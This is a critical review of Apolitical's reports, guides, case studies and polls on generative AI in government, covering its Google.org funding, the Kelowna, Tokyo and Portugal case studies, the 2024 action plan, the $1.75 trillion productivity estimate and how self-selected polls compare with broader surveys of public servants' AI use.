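# Apolitical's publications and guides on AI in government

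## What Apolitical publishes on AI, for whom, and who pays for it

Apolitical is a London company that runs an online network and learning platform for public servants, meaning anyone who works for a national, regional or local government or a public body. Members read articles, take short courses, join online events and swap advice with people who do similar jobs in other countries. Since 2023 the company has also regularly published material on artificial intelligence in government: polls, reports, case studies, a planning framework for senior officials and a self-assessment tool. Most of it concerns generative AI tools, such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, which produce text, images or code on request. News outlets repeat the figures, and some governments have made Apolitical's training compulsory. How much readers should rely on this material depends partly on how Apolitical gathers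 it and who pays for it.

### The company

Lisa Witter and Robyn Scott founded Apolitical in 2015, and Scott is its chief executive. The company won a grant under the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme, so it has an entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of the research it funds. *A social network for civil servants around the world*, as the entry is titled, reproduces the company's own pitch. According to this pitch, the platform had gone online in June 2017, more than 16,000 policymakers used its private network, and the company had 22 employees. Apolitical planned a subscription service and a marketplace. Its main target in the private sector, years before ChatGPT existed, was small firms with technology to sell to governments.

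The network has grown a great deal since. In July 2025, Apolitical's *The Government AI Campus in Action* (2025) reported more than 270,000 verified public servants across 170 countries. By May 2026 the company claimed half a million, and its "About" page now gives "more than 500,000". These are Apolitical's own counts, and members are not necessarily regular users. The membership figure is also separate from the 500,000 people trained in AI that Apolitical (2026) announced on 19 May, which includes civil servants who took a course through their own government's platform.

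Apolitical's *Government is critical to solving global challenges* describes the company as a for-profit business backed by impact investors and a Certified B Corporation. B Lab, a non-profit body, gives that certification to firms that meet its social and environmental standards. Certified firms can still make and distribute profits. Apolitical's website and reports carry the copyright of Apolitical Group Limited. The official British register, in Companies House's *Company Overview for APOLITICAL GROUP LIMITED (09812036)*, lists it as a private limited company incorporated on 6 October 2015, but does not state its purpose. Apolitical is sometimes mistaken for a charity, and a June 2024 news story on Nordot wrongly called it a "not-for-profit organisation".

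The confusion most likely comes from the Apolitical Foundation, a separate non-profit that trains people to run for political office. Witter is its chief executive. Its endowment consists of stock options in Apolitical, so the foundation also stands to gain if the company does well.

### The Government AI Campus

Nearly everything Apolitical publishes on AI now belongs to the Government AI Campus, a free programme for public servants that it launched in July 2023 and runs almost entirely online. By July 2025 the programme had four courses. The introductory one, "Understand How AI Impacts You and Your Government", dates from September 2023. A second, with content from Stanford Online, covers how AI works and how governments might regulate it, and the other two cover leadership and healthcare. The programme also includes a discussion community, a list of a hundred prominent officials in the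 field, and events, of which there were more than thirty in the first two years.

Apolitical calls the aim of this work "AI readiness", meaning how far a government or its staff have the strategy, skills, rules and data they need to use AI well. The company measures it with the AI Readiness Check, an online self-assessment that takes about six minutes. Respondents answer as Leaders (who set AI strategy), Implementers (who deliver AI projects) or Users (who only work with the tools). Each person then gets recommendations drawn from nearly a hundred resources. Apolitical describes the check as an entry point to the Campus.

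Apolitical also gets most of its data from the Campus. For the 2025 report, it drew on monthly polls of Campus participants, a larger survey, assessments of learners' needs and answers to the AI Readiness Check. The most common of these instruments is the community poll, a short, voluntary poll of members. Its respondents are therefore self-selected and may differ from public servants in general. In particular, people who have signed up for a programme about AI are probably keener on AI than colleagues who have not. Apolitical partly acknowledges this when it attributes high rates of use to public servants "engaged on the AI Campus", but elsewhere the same report refers only to "public servants".

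The report also uses event registrations as evidence that public servants want practical and relevant training. One chart ranks six event topics by number of sign-ups, with "How to use AI tools in your work in government" first at 2,757 and "Guarding democracy in the age of AI" last at 473. The ranking is decent evidence of which events this audience will make time for, but weaker evidence of what governments need. The chart also does not show how often each topic ran or how hard Apolitical promoted it.

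Apolitical polls and assesses the people who come to its courses and events, then uses their answers in its reports. The reports conclude that officials need more training, which the Campus provides. A good training provider asks its learners what they want and tries to supply it, but readers could mistake the results for a survey of the world's civil services.

### The publications

These are the main items on AI up to the summer of 2026:

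- November 2023: *Generative AI in Government*, from a quarterly series of "global insights".
- February 2024: case studies of governments using AI, a joint production with Microsoft.
- April 2024: *Building AI Capability in Government*, a report on the abilities governments need to develop.
- 31 July 2024: *Building the AI-Ready Government: An Essential Action Plan for Leaders*, a framework for senior officials, or "the action plan" for short.
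- 8 May 2025: *What's Top of Mind for Public Servants in 2025*, a report on government work in general.
- 7 July 2025: *The Government AI Campus in Action*, the company's account of the programme's first two years.
- January 2026: a briefing on the AI Readiness Check, for which Apolitical (2026) used nearly 5,000 responses from the previous year.
- 7 May 2026: Apolitical's *What’s top of mind for public servants in 2026* (2026), with AI as one of five themes.
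- 8 July 2026: the Government AI Navigator, a free online library that Apolitical (2026) opened with 300 AI projects from more than 50 countries.

Apolitical's own pages give conflicting dates for the action plan and the AI Readiness Check. The *News* page lists the action plan under July 2024, while the 2025 report lists it under August. The *News* page says the AI Readiness Check launched on 12 March 2024, but the 2025 report says January 2025. The news entry sits between items from December 2024 and April 2025, so "2024" looks like a typo for 2025, and the tool was probably live for some weeks before Apolitical announced it.

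Apolitical's May 2026 report also seems to reuse figures from an earlier poll. In January 2025 Apolitical asked 625 community members what would make them more confident with AI; 39% chose training and 29% chose guidelines. The description of the 2026 report has 39% naming training as their top ask and 29% giving priority to guidance. The figures could match because opinion didn't change in sixteen months, but that seems less likely. The report's stated evidence base is also hard to interpret. It lists 250 interviews, 150 polls and "nearly 400 surveys", while the 2025 edition had two surveys, so the newer number may count individual responses.

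### The funders and their interests

The Campus is free for public servants. Its first funders were Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, and the Rockefeller Foundation, an American philanthropy. Google.org then became much the more visible of the two. On 18 June 2024, Tech.eu's *Apolitical granted $5M from Google.org for government AI training* (2024) reported a $5 million grant to expand the programme. Apolitical said the money would pay for five new courses, briefings for senior decision-makers, a "thought leadership series", translation into ten languages, and new tools and frameworks for people who run governments. The action plan, published six weeks later, and the AI Readiness Check, published the following winter, both fit that description, though the grant announcement doesn't mention them.

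In February 2026 Apolitical (2026) announced another $2 million from Google.org for two AI-powered tools, the Navigator and a policy research assistant called PolicyNova. A month later Apolitical (2026) became a "strategic partner" on a $30 million Google.org fund for organisations that help governments use AI. According to *MEET THE GOOGLE.ORG IMPACT CHALLENGE*, the $30 million goes to the fund's recipients, who also get free technical help from Google's AI experts. The two grants to Apolitical with published amounts total $7 million, slightly more than the £5 million it raised from investors in 2022 was worth at the time. Google.org also supports other trainers. Google has announced $15 million for AI training in the American government workforce, and the recipients include InnovateUS and the Partnership for Public Service.

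Google sells AI models and cloud computing to governments, and Microsoft, Apolitical's partner on the 2024 case studies, sells them Copilot. A government that decides it must become "AI-ready" will eventually buy something, and these two companies are among the most likely to sell it. Google's commercial and charitable sides are also connected here. When the 2025 report came out, Apolitical (2025) quoted a Google vice president for government affairs on Google.org's pride in funding the Campus.

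Funding more plausibly affects which questions Apolitical asks than how its reports are worded, and none of this is evidence that a funder changed any wording. The action plan's stages run from foundation to acceleration to scale, with no obvious place for a government that has examined a use of AI and sensibly rejected it. The choice of outside evidence can also favor adoption. The 2025 report opens with a forecast by Boston Consulting Group, which advises clients on adopting AI, that generative AI will bring governments $1.75 trillion a year in productivity gains. The forecast is for 2033, a date the report gives only several pages later.

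Apolitical has its own commercial interest, which may matter more than Google's. Its home page invites governments to book a demonstration of Futura, which it calls its flagship AI platform. Futura is supposed to show where AI would have the greatest impact in an institution. Apolitical also sells "Academies", training programmes that carry both its own and the customer's branding. Carahsoft, a reseller, offers these to public bodies on its page *Apolitical Solutions for the Public Sector* and lists the AI Readiness Check among the tools, so the free material also helps promote Apolitical's paid products.

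Apolitical regularly reports that officials use AI without guidance or training. That finding helps a company that provides training, so it doesn't earn the extra trust readers often give interested parties when they report something unwelcome. Scott cited this lack of guidance and training when she welcomed the $5 million grant. Later launches followed the same pattern. Apolitical announced PolicyNova with a poll of 140 policymakers, 87% of whom said that their work had become more complex, and launched the Navigator with a finding that 40% of public servants spend a week or more collecting evidence before they start something new. The numbers may well be right, but they are still worth checking against sources that have nothing to sell.

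Apolitical defends the work by arguing that governments cannot stay out of AI and must become capable with it to keep pace with its threats as well as its opportunities. The Campus is meant to teach officials to govern AI as well as to apply it. The reasoning, stated a little more fully than the company states it, is that officials who use AI become better buyers and regulators of it. Someone who has watched a chatbot invent a source is harder to win over with exaggerated claims, and a ministry with no technical understanding will depend on what vendors tell it. This seems a good argument for training, including training that a vendor's charity pays for, but it supports high rates of use much less directly. Learning to write prompts teaches an official little about contract terms or liability, and familiarity with one company's product can make it harder to switch to another.

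The Campus covers how to govern AI, but its audience comes mostly to learn how to use it. Of the six event topics in the 2025 chart, the three on using AI at work drew 7,176 registrations, and the three on regulation, open data and democracy drew 1,954. A newer project focuses more on oversight. In August 2026 Apolitical (2026) and India's Capacity Building Commission, the body behind the country's civil service training programme, began research into what officials and institutions need to govern AI well. They plan to review the literature and interview senior officials and outside experts, and one of their questions is whether governments should allow public chatbots for official work at all.

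## The guides and case studies: Kelowna, Tokyo, Portugal and the 2024 action plan

Apolitical teaches largely through examples. Some of its most detailed are in *Transforming Public Sector Services Using Generative AI* (2024), a seventeen-page Microsoft report produced with Apolitical. It covers the Canadian city of Kelowna, the Tokyo Metropolitan Government and Portugal, which all started using generative AI within about a year of ChatGPT's release. Each case study is based on an interview with one senior official, and describes the project and the official's advice to others.

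### Kelowna's permit chatbots

Kelowna, British Columbia, is short of housing and wanted to issue building permits faster. Jazz Pabla, the city's director of information services, described property developers waiting six months for one. With a $350,000 grant from the province, the city built two chatbots. One, from zammo.ai, answers questions about what people may build. The other uses Microsoft's Copilot to guide applicants through the permit application. The IT team worked in two-week cycles with the planning department, and planners and developers tried unfinished versions. No formal training existed, so the team learned by trial and error, with help from Microsoft's AI staff.

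The case study's subtitle claims that Kelowna's approach has "rapidly accelerated" permitting, but nothing in the text supports this. The city had quietly launched the question-answering tool in 2023 and didn't yet have enough data to measure staff hours saved or questions answered. The case study instead gives figures for a different service, the digital assistant on City Hall's phone line. It dealt with 79,000 queries in 2023, out of about 96,000 that City Hall answered in total, "almost 9 times more" than the year before.

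Those figures are hard to interpret. Even without the assistant's share, City Hall answered some 17,000 queries, well above the previous year's total of roughly 10,000 or 11,000. Perhaps the city changed how it counted, or answered calls it used to miss. Either way, the volume of answers doesn't show whether they were right. It is also weak evidence about permits, where much of the delay may come from the planners' review, which neither chatbot carries out.

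### Tokyo's private ChatGPT

In June 2023 Governor Yuriko Koike announced that Tokyo's metropolitan government would use ChatGPT for drafting, generating ideas and other clerical work. The city set up a private version, for staff only, through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, with assurances that Microsoft would not store employees' prompts or train its models on them. It used GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is now several generations old.

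Before the general release, 300 employees tested the tool, and a brainstorming session produced about 200 possible uses. Staff who want to use it must first complete a declaration with four rules:

- Do not enter highly confidential information.
- Do not generate text that infringes copyright.
- Check every answer independently.
- Label any AI answer that you use directly.

Gen Ozeki, a senior director in the city's digital services bureau, called the usage guidelines the hardest part of the project because they had to satisfy so many parties. The bureau consulted scholars, lawyers, developers and service providers, then published its guide online for other cities.

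Two months after the launch, the bureau surveyed 50,000 employees. The report doesn't include the results, which would probably have been its best evidence. Ozeki said only that the bureau hoped to learn how much time staff felt they were saving and whether they felt their work had improved. Such impressions are useful, but people can easily misjudge how long a task would have taken without the tool. Tokyo's finance bureau would apparently want more than impressions, since it would ask for an explanation of the efficiency gains before paying for any expansion.

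### Portugal's virtual assistant

Portugal's Administrative Modernisation Agency (AMA) wanted to shorten the queues at public service desks, where people would wait their turn, find they had brought the wrong document and have to start again. In late 2023 the agency began piloting an assistant, in the form of a talking avatar, for a single service: the digital key that citizens use to log in to government websites. The agency built the assistant with two start-ups, Defined.AI and Daredata, using Azure OpenAI.

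AMA's staff turned technical manuals into a database of common questions and answers. Senior colleagues from the content team and the contact centre reviewed it, and the team reworded some answers to match the terms citizens use. João Dias, the agency's president, said accuracy rose from 40% to 90% in two weeks.

This is the report's only before-and-after measure of quality. The result is plausible because chatbots tend to do better with good reference text, but the report doesn't give the number of questions tested or identify who marked the answers. If the team retested the assistant on the questions it had just fixed, 90% overstates how well it would handle new ones. Even if the figure is accurate, one answer in ten was wrong. AMA prepared for errors by telling users that they were talking to a machine that could make mistakes and by having staff monitor its answers.

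The launch went less well. AMA sent out a press release the night before a public demonstration, and so many people tried the assistant that the system crashed. Dias now recommends holding the demonstration within an hour of any announcement. The agency still planned to extend the assistant to other services and offer it in 15 to 20 languages, mainly for immigrants.

### How much the three cases can prove

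Each account relies on statements from the official responsible for the project. None has a comparison group, such as a similar office without the tool, so even a measured improvement could have had other causes. All three governments used Microsoft technology. There is no explanation of how the cases were chosen, and a vendor has little reason to feature a customer whose project failed.

The report ends with six lessons: start small, collaborate, work in short cycles, deal with risks early, train staff and use early results to win support. This is sensible advice, but three favourable cases can't show that following it led to success, because failed projects may have started small too. The advice about suppliers needs more caution. Pabla put a strong relationship with the AI provider at the centre of building trust, and the report recommends "collaboration with trusted AI providers" as a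 protection against data leaks. The six lessons don't mention that a government also needs to be able to check what its provider does and to leave if necessary.

The accounts are probably most reliable on unflattering details, such as a crashed demonstration and difficulties with writing guidelines, because officials had no obvious reason to invent them. Other governments can easily learn from both problems.

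### The action plan

Apolitical followed with its own framework for leaders on 31 July 2024, describing it as a guide to the "large-scale, responsible and ethical use of generative AI". The Spanish edition, *Cómo preparar a las Administraciones para la IA* (2024), is 42 pages long and addresses heads of ministries and departments, directors-general and legislators. Apolitical uses "governance" to mean an organisation's internal rules for using AI, explicitly excluding legislation.

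The framework is a grid of three areas and three stages. At the foundation stage an organisation understands how generative AI affects it, trains its staff and agrees on what responsible use means. At the acceleration stage it runs pilots and sets up processes to manage the risks. At the scale stage AI is part of its normal workflows and services. An organisation can be at different stages in different areas. The main tasks for leaders are these:

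| | Foundation | Acceleration | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strategy** | Learn what generative AI can and cannot do; choose areas for experiments | Run internal experiments; plan purchasing with commercial staff; use the lessons to design public pilots | Build AI into workflows and services; find new uses; exchange applications with other bodies |
| **People and skills** | Teach the basics, including how to write prompts; set up training for each role | Start peer communities; catalogue useful tools and courses; train teams to check AI output | Keep skills current; create a centre of excellence with other departments |
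| **Institutional governance** | Write guidelines; set criteria for adoption, including privacy and environmental effects | Create an oversight board; define "adverse events"; test tools before use and retire them safely; disclose AI use | Keep guidelines and red lines up to date; publish documented reviews |

The governance row is the most concrete. An official could use the acceleration cell in a meeting to find out fairly quickly what the organisation lacks. The adoption criteria and the procedures for retiring tools also give leaders some grounds for turning a tool down.

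In its 2024 action plan, Apolitical advises leaders to begin with internal work, because mistakes in services for the public have worse consequences. Tokyo had done this, while the Kelowna and Portugal projects began with chatbots for the public. Apolitical also encourages patience, citing a statistic that fewer than 20% of digital government projects fully achieve their aims.

The plan is weaker on how to tell whether a project has worked. One checklist item asks leaders to design experiments to "test and validate the positive application" of generative AI, in literal translation, which comes close to assuming the result. In a fairer experiment, leaders would first decide which findings would end the project. Apolitical quotes Pedro Masson of ENAP, Brazil's national school of public administration, who suggests measuring results by counting the steps in a task before and after. The method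 is cheap and clear, but it misses errors, so a cut from five steps to two would look like an improvement even if the shorter process produced more appeals.

Some of the interviews are more sceptical than the framework around them. Ott Velsberg, Estonia's chief data officer, said that governments commonly look for quick success and underestimate how complex AI projects are. Apolitical also quotes a working group of the Broadband Commission, a body set up by two United Nations agencies. The group counts copying another country's AI solution without regard to local conditions among the biggest mistakes a country can make. That warning applies to anyone reading the Kelowna, Tokyo and Portugal cases as models. The plan repeats the earlier report's six common uses of generative AI, from faster public services to writing code, in the same order.

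Code for America, an American non-profit, describes four stages in its *Government AI Landscape Assessment* (2026): readiness, piloting, implementation and impact. It judges that most US states are still at an early stage and that very few combine full adoption with "robust measurement". Apolitical's path stops at scale, and no item on its checklist for that stage requires leaders to show that services have improved. The framework in *Enablers, guardrails and engagement for unlocking trustworthy AI*, from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, is broader and includes binding rules and citizens' assemblies. Apolitical's plan doesn't cover legislation and gives the public a smaller role, mainly as partners in AI projects. A minister would need something like the OECD's framework, but Apolitical's narrower plan may be easier to use for a department head, who can't change the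 law.

The recorded use of the plan comes from Apolitical itself, which reports that it has trained government teams in places including Scotland and South Africa to adapt the framework, and that organisers invited it to present the framework at conferences in Canada and Milan. The company later based its AI Readiness Check on the same framework. This is evidence of interest, but Apolitical doesn't describe what the Scottish or South African teams did differently after the training.

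The plan is available in eleven languages, although Apolitical's *Building the AI-Ready Government* page gives the total as ten before listing eleven. The Spanish translation has at least one significant mistake. It uses "rutas de ampliación", or routes for expansion, where the English presumably had "escalation" routes, meaning procedures for reporting misuse upwards.

### Scott's five recommendations

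The day the plan came out, Scott (2024), in *'You have to use the technology yourself'*, offered British civil servants a shorter version in five recommendations:

- Leaders should use AI themselves.
- Staff need clear guidance that adapts as the technology changes.
- Organisations should plan for experiments, including "sandboxes" where they can try riskier uses under controlled conditions.
- Existing teams need training, in basic digital and data skills as well as AI.
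- Governments should consult citizens early.

Scott gives the most vivid example of the first of these, a leader who had launched an AI lab without ever using AI and relied on watching a teenager use it.

The most interesting of the five arguments is about guidance. Scott observes that governments often issue a single set of rules for everyone, usually written with the most dangerous applications in mind, and that these rules restrict harmless uses too. Where staff have no guidance, cautious officials avoid AI even when it would help, and impatient ones use it where they shouldn't.

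This is plausible, but Scott's evidence is a poll in which only 35% of public servants had received any guidance. That shows a lack of rules, but not whether the existing ones are too strict. Tokyo is something of a counterexample. It gave all its staff the same four rules, which left most everyday tasks open because they covered confidentiality, copyright and checking rather than listing permitted uses. Guidance that varies with risk also requires staff to judge the risk of their own tasks. For example, summarising meeting notes may seem harmless, but the notes could include someone's medical history. Apolitical later concluded from interviews that detailed advice for small teams can influence behaviour most. Such advice would help staff judge risk, though somebody has to write it for each team.

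Scott illustrates the section on consulting citizens with the Dutch welfare scandal, in which faulty automated decisions did serious harm. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021, although Scott writes that it "nearly brought down a government".

### The $1.75 trillion estimate

Apolitical's 2025 report opens with a forecast of $1.75 trillion a year in productivity gains, which also appears in the Microsoft report and the action plan. The Microsoft report's footnote for the forecast leads to a Deloitte page about an Australian chatbot. The 2025 report correctly cites Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which announced the estimate on 30 November 2023 (BCG, 2023).

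BCG's *Unlocking GenAI Opportunities in the Government* explains its method in two sentences. Its $1.75 trillion estimate uses "inputs from Pearson-Faethm modeling" and covers every level of government. Wray (2023), in *Generative AI could boost government productivity by $1.75 trillion a year*, describes Faethm as a proprietary model of how technologies affect jobs and tasks in each country. Models of this kind usually divide jobs into tasks, estimate how much time a technology could save on each and put a price on the hours saved. The $1.75 trillion is therefore a projection rather than a gain observed in any government's accounts, and outsiders can't easily check its assumptions.

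BCG's estimate also covers health care, education, transport and security, so part of the gain would have to come from hospitals and schools. BCG expects governments mostly to use the freed time for other work, so the estimate is not a forecast of money saved, although the headline of Route Fifty's *Generative AI could save governments nearly $1.8T annually* (2023) makes it sound like one.

The action plan puts the number of public servants worldwide at 200 million. Divided evenly among them, BCG's estimated gain of $1.75 trillion a year comes to $8,750 each, more than many officials in poorer countries earn. However, BCG may count a larger workforce, and it expects much of the gain to be in rich countries, including $519 billion in the United States.

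Other estimates are much lower. McKinsey's *Gen AI's productivity possibilities* (2024) estimates nearly half a trillion dollars for the public sector, health care and education together. For Britain, BCG projects $128 billion a year by 2033, while Public First's *Generative AI could save UK's public sector up to £38 billion*, which Google Cloud commissioned, estimates at most about $50 billion by 2030. These numbers don't strictly contradict each other, because their dates and definitions differ. But the consultants' estimates for roughly the same thing differ by a factor of three, so none is precise enough to plan a budget around. BCG's *What Will AI Do for Government?* (2026) still gives the $1.75 trillion figure, although the technology has changed greatly since 2023.

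Using the number to argue for adoption has another problem. BCG's chief AI ethics officer, Steve Mills, told Route Fifty that governments that adopt technology fast are likely to benefit most. The estimate thus describes what generative AI might be worth if governments adopt it successfully, and pilots like Kelowna's still had to show that governments could do this.

### What officials read and attend

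Officials favour practical AI guidance in both their reading and their choice of events. According to *AI curiosity and climate change* (Dunton, 2026), the best-performing article in Apolitical's 2026 report was a guide to getting better results from Copilot, and practical AI sessions consistently drew the strongest engagement of its regular events. In the 2025 event figures, a session on lessons from AI regulation around the world drew 845 registrations, less than a third as many as the top session on using AI tools.

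Nearly every public servant writes emails and reports, but very few draft or enforce rules on AI. A turnout of 845 may therefore be large for such a specialist subject, and the gap doesn't necessarily mean that officials neglect regulation.

In May 2024, Apolitical wrote a post for London's councils on LOTI's *Building AI capability in government* page. The post touches on practical uses of AI, mentioning research, writing and planning, and notes that different uses call for different skills, such as protecting privacy, avoiding bias and writing good prompts. It doesn't explain how to do any of these, and instead invites readers to join the Campus, which had 10,000 free places.

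The guides give much less space to regulation. The Microsoft report has one paragraph on international rules, which covers the guiding principles and code of conduct for advanced AI that G7 leaders endorsed in December 2023.

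## The polls on AI use, guidance and training

Since March 2023 Apolitical has repeatedly asked public servants in its network whether they use generative AI at work. The share who say yes has more than doubled, according to Apolitical's 2025 report on the Campus:

| Date | Use generative AI at work | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 39% | 289 |
| May 2023 | 45% | not stated |
| July 2023 | 54% | not stated |
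| December 2023 | 59% | not stated |
| June 2024 | 59% | 594 |
| July 2025 | 82% | 304 |

The average sample was 496, so the three polls without a stated size probably had about 600 answers each. The June 2024 figure comes from a longer questionnaire, the Generative AI in Government Survey. Most of the other figures come from quick polls. Apolitical's *Could ChatGPT help solve the burnout crisis in government* describes one from early May 2023, when more than 3,200 people registered for an online event and nearly 800 answered a Zoom poll on generative AI. The 45% figure may come from that poll, though Apolitical doesn't link the two.

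Scott also described the 59% as people who had "experimented with" generative AI, whereas the chart counts people who "are using" it. An official who tried ChatGPT once has experimented with it, but isn't really a user. Microsoft gives Apolitical's figures for July 2023, when 22% of members used generative AI for research and 19% for help with writing.

### Use has outrun support

Apolitical's main finding is that officials started using AI before their employers had prepared them for it. In June 2024, 59% used it, 35% had received guidance and 15% had received training. By July 2025, 82% used it, 51% had received guidance and 25% had received training. The gap between use and training widened from 44 to 57 percentage points, and the gap between use and guidance widened from 24 to 31.

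At least 57% of respondents were using AI without training. The share was 57% if everyone with training also used AI. If some of them didn't, it was higher, up to a maximum of 75%.

Whether support is falling behind depends on the measure. Training grew proportionally faster than use, from about 25 trained people for every 100 users in 2024 to about 30 a year later. But training started from such a low level that the gap between the two, in percentage points, still widened.

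Apolitical warns that people without guidance or training are more likely to use AI ineffectively or unsafely. That seems right, but the poll figures don't measure mistakes. They also don't define training, so a half-hour webinar may count as much as a week-long course. Only a quarter of respondents reported any AI training, which is a little odd for members of a training programme's community. Perhaps they counted only training from their employer, or had joined because they had received none.

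### How volunteers can distort the result

Apolitical polls volunteers, so its results probably overcount keen users of AI.

Suppose that 500 out of 1,000 officials use AI and 500 don't. If 23% of the users answer a poll but only 5% of the non-users do, the pollster gets 115 answers from users and 25 from the rest. The poll shows 82% using AI, exactly Apolitical's figure for July 2025, although the true share is half. In general, if *p* is the true share of users, and users are *r* times as likely as others to answer, the poll will show:

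*pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*)

In the example, *p* is 0.5 and *r* is 4.6. A ratio that high can build up if users are two-thirds more likely than non-users to take each of three steps: joining the network, going on to its AI community, and answering once there.

This doesn't mean the true figure was 50%. The trouble is that the poll can't distinguish 50% from 70%, because nobody knows *r*.

Chance matters much less than selection. For a random sample of 304 people, the usual 95% margin of error would be about 4 points either way. Collecting more answers would shrink that margin but wouldn't fix the selection problem. Apolitical says nearly 5,000 people took the AI Readiness Check in 2025, but they were also volunteers, so they aren't a cross-section either.

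The trend could still be informative even if the levels are too high, provided the same sort of people answered each time. If the ratio stayed at 4.6, the 59% of June 2024 would correspond to a true figure of about 24%, and real use would have roughly doubled in a year. But the 2024 figure came from a survey and the 2025 figure from a community poll with half as many answers, so a change in who responded could have produced much of the rise. Use probably did grow that year, but the 23-point increase doesn't measure how fast.

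The figures on training and guidance could be biased in either direction. Keen AI users may seek out courses, which would make the 25% too high, but officials whose employers offer neither may turn to Apolitical instead, which would make it too low.

People often drop these qualifications when they repeat the numbers. Apolitical itself announced that "only 15% of public servants" had received AI training. CIO Africa's *Why building AI ready governments is more urgent than ever* presented the 82% as true of public servants in general, without mentioning that it came from a poll of 304 people.

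### Use in other surveys

Broader surveys mostly find less use, although none asked quite the same question of the same people.

The poll closest in date to Apolitical's is American. Eagle Hill Consulting's *61 Percent of Government Employees Haven't Used Artificial Intelligence at Work* (2024) reports that 61% of federal, state and local employees never used generative AI for their jobs, and only 8% used it daily. According to Digital IT News' *Eagle Hill Finds 61% of Government Employees Are not Using AI*, Ipsos polled 570 government employees between 4 and 7 June 2024, as part of a random sample of American workers. In the same month, Apolitical found that 59% of its respondents used generative AI. Some of the difference may be national, since Apolitical's respondents come from many countries.

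*AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (Giesecke, 2024), a survey from Stanford University's Hoover Institution, found even lower use. Of more than 1,000 public employees in twelve American states, 25.6% used generative AI for work and 16.5% used it at least weekly. The survey covered school districts, universities and state and local government, so it included many people who rarely sit at a desk. None of the staff who manage buildings used generative AI, and only 4% of those in law enforcement did. Participants volunteered here too, after an email invitation, so the survey isn't a perfect benchmark.

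Apolitical cites this survey in its 2025 report to show that AI use varies between jobs, quoting 71% for higher education, 25% for scientists and 9% for social workers. It leaves out the overall figure of about a quarter, the natural comparison for its own chart. Instead, it says that its high figures match those from large government pilots. But employers give pilot staff the tool, so high use in pilots doesn't tell us much about everyone else.

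New Zealand has the best evidence. According to *What is the Public Service Census?*, the country's Public Service Commission surveys everyone who works in a government department, and 68.5% of them answered in March 2025. The AI question was one of many, so people had little reason to take part because of it. The commission's *Public Service Census System Report* covers 44,737 responses. Of these respondents, 5% used AI for work daily, 7% weekly and 2% monthly. Another 18% had tried it but didn't use it regularly, and 67% had never tried it. Overall, the commission reports that 33% had ever used AI and 14% used it regularly.

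Even if everyone who didn't answer the census had used AI, the share of New Zealand's public servants who had ever done so would be about 54%, far below 82%. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because Apolitical's poll came four months later and drew on other countries, and use was growing. But use would have had to grow remarkably fast to explain most of the difference. The wording of the question also matters a lot, since more than half of the people in the census who had ever used AI didn't use it regularly.

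A union survey from the same country gives some idea of how relying on volunteers can affect results. In April 2025 the PSA's *Worker Involvement Critical In Developing AI For The Good Of Aotearoa* reported that 45% of respondents personally used AI, compared with 33% in the census. The PSA represents public and community service workers, a wider group than the census covers, and its survey was specifically about AI. If the populations were otherwise alike, a response rate only about 1.7 times as high among AI users as among non-users would raise the figure from 33% to 45%.

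The British figures are harder to compare. The UK Civil Service's *Civil Service People Survey 2025* (2026) had 343,961 responses, a rate of 59%. One of its two questions about AI asked how much time people thought they had saved with AI tools, and 27% said an hour or more a week. That figure leaves out people who use AI every day but save less than an hour a week, so it is compatible with a high rate of use. It is also the score of the median organisation rather than the share of all respondents. Dunton's *People Survey 2025* (2026) reports that scores ranged from 6.5% at the Scottish courts service to 57% at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. A network that recruits mainly from workplaces like the department will get very different answers from one that recruits from workplaces like the courts service.

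*Civil servants should be more involved in shaping AI adoption, report says* (Markson, 2026) describes a British survey from March 2026 by the Fabian Society, a think tank, and the FDA, the union for senior civil servants. Of 2,067 civil servants, 72% had introduced AI to improve their team's work or would like to. This figure is close to Apolitical's, but it combines people who use AI with people who only want to.

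The best outside support for Apolitical's polls comes from Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026), in which 74% of 3,335 public servants in ten countries used AI. Public First's *Methodology* gives the survey dates as 15 November to 5 December 2025, about four months after Apolitical's last poll. The respondents belonged to online panels whose members answer surveys for a small payment. Panel members also volunteer, and are probably more comfortable with technology than average, but most presumably didn't join out of an interest in AI, which makes this a better sample than Apolitical's for measuring AI use.

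The research isn't wholly independent, however, because Google sponsored it as well as funding the Campus. Public First also recruited about 300 people in each country, so Singapore has as much weight in the sample as India.

Together, these surveys support the claim that use has grown quickly and make it plausible that by late 2025 most officials in many countries used AI at least sometimes. They give little support to Apolitical's earlier figures as estimates for all public servants. I also think the 82% is too high for July 2025, though it is unclear by how much.

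### Training and guidance in other surveys

Apolitical's findings on support are more consistent with other research. The PSA found that only 12% of its respondents had received training in using AI at work, while 94% of users had started on their own initiative. Eagle Hill Consulting found that most AI users in American government were also teaching themselves.

Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption*, a factsheet on the 345 British respondents, reports that 37% had received some AI training, 54% had received none, and 46% said their leaders gave no clear guidance. The 37% is higher than Apolitical's global figure of 25%. PoliticsHome's *Nearly half civil servants doubt get proper training use AI* reports on a survey of 3,000 members of the union Prospect, in which 49% weren't confident of getting the training they would need and 24% were. When the British government launched AI training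 for the whole civil service in October 2025, UK Civil Service's *One Big Thing AI for All is live* (2025) said that only 28% of civil servants felt confident using AI at work.

The Hoover survey had similar results on guidance. The Hoover Institution reports that 51% of respondents didn't know whether their organisation had any policy on the risks of AI, and 9% said it had none.

The same survey's figure for training is the only result here that seems to contradict Apolitical's directly. The Hoover Institution says that more than 70% of respondents had received some formal training in generative AI, against Apolitical's 15% in the same year. It would be surprising if nearly three times as many people had taken a course as had ever used the tools. Giesecke charts "relative frequency" without saying whether it counts all respondents, only some of them, or answers where people could tick several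 boxes. The largest category, at 40%, is online courses and webinars, so a loose definition of training may explain part of the high figure. I wouldn't put much weight on it until it is clear what the 70% is a percentage of.

### Leaders and optimists

Scott claimed in July 2024 that only about 10–20% of leaders had experimented with AI, compared with 59% of public servants overall. This suggests that leaders are holding back staff who are more likely to have tried AI, and supports the advice that leaders should try it themselves.

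Giesecke found the opposite pattern. AI use rose with rank, from 14% of ordinary employees to 19% of supervisors, 22% of senior supervisors and 23% of heads of organisations. All four figures are below the survey's overall 25.6%, so the breakdown must omit many users, perhaps those in universities. It is the only breakdown by rank here with published numbers for each level.

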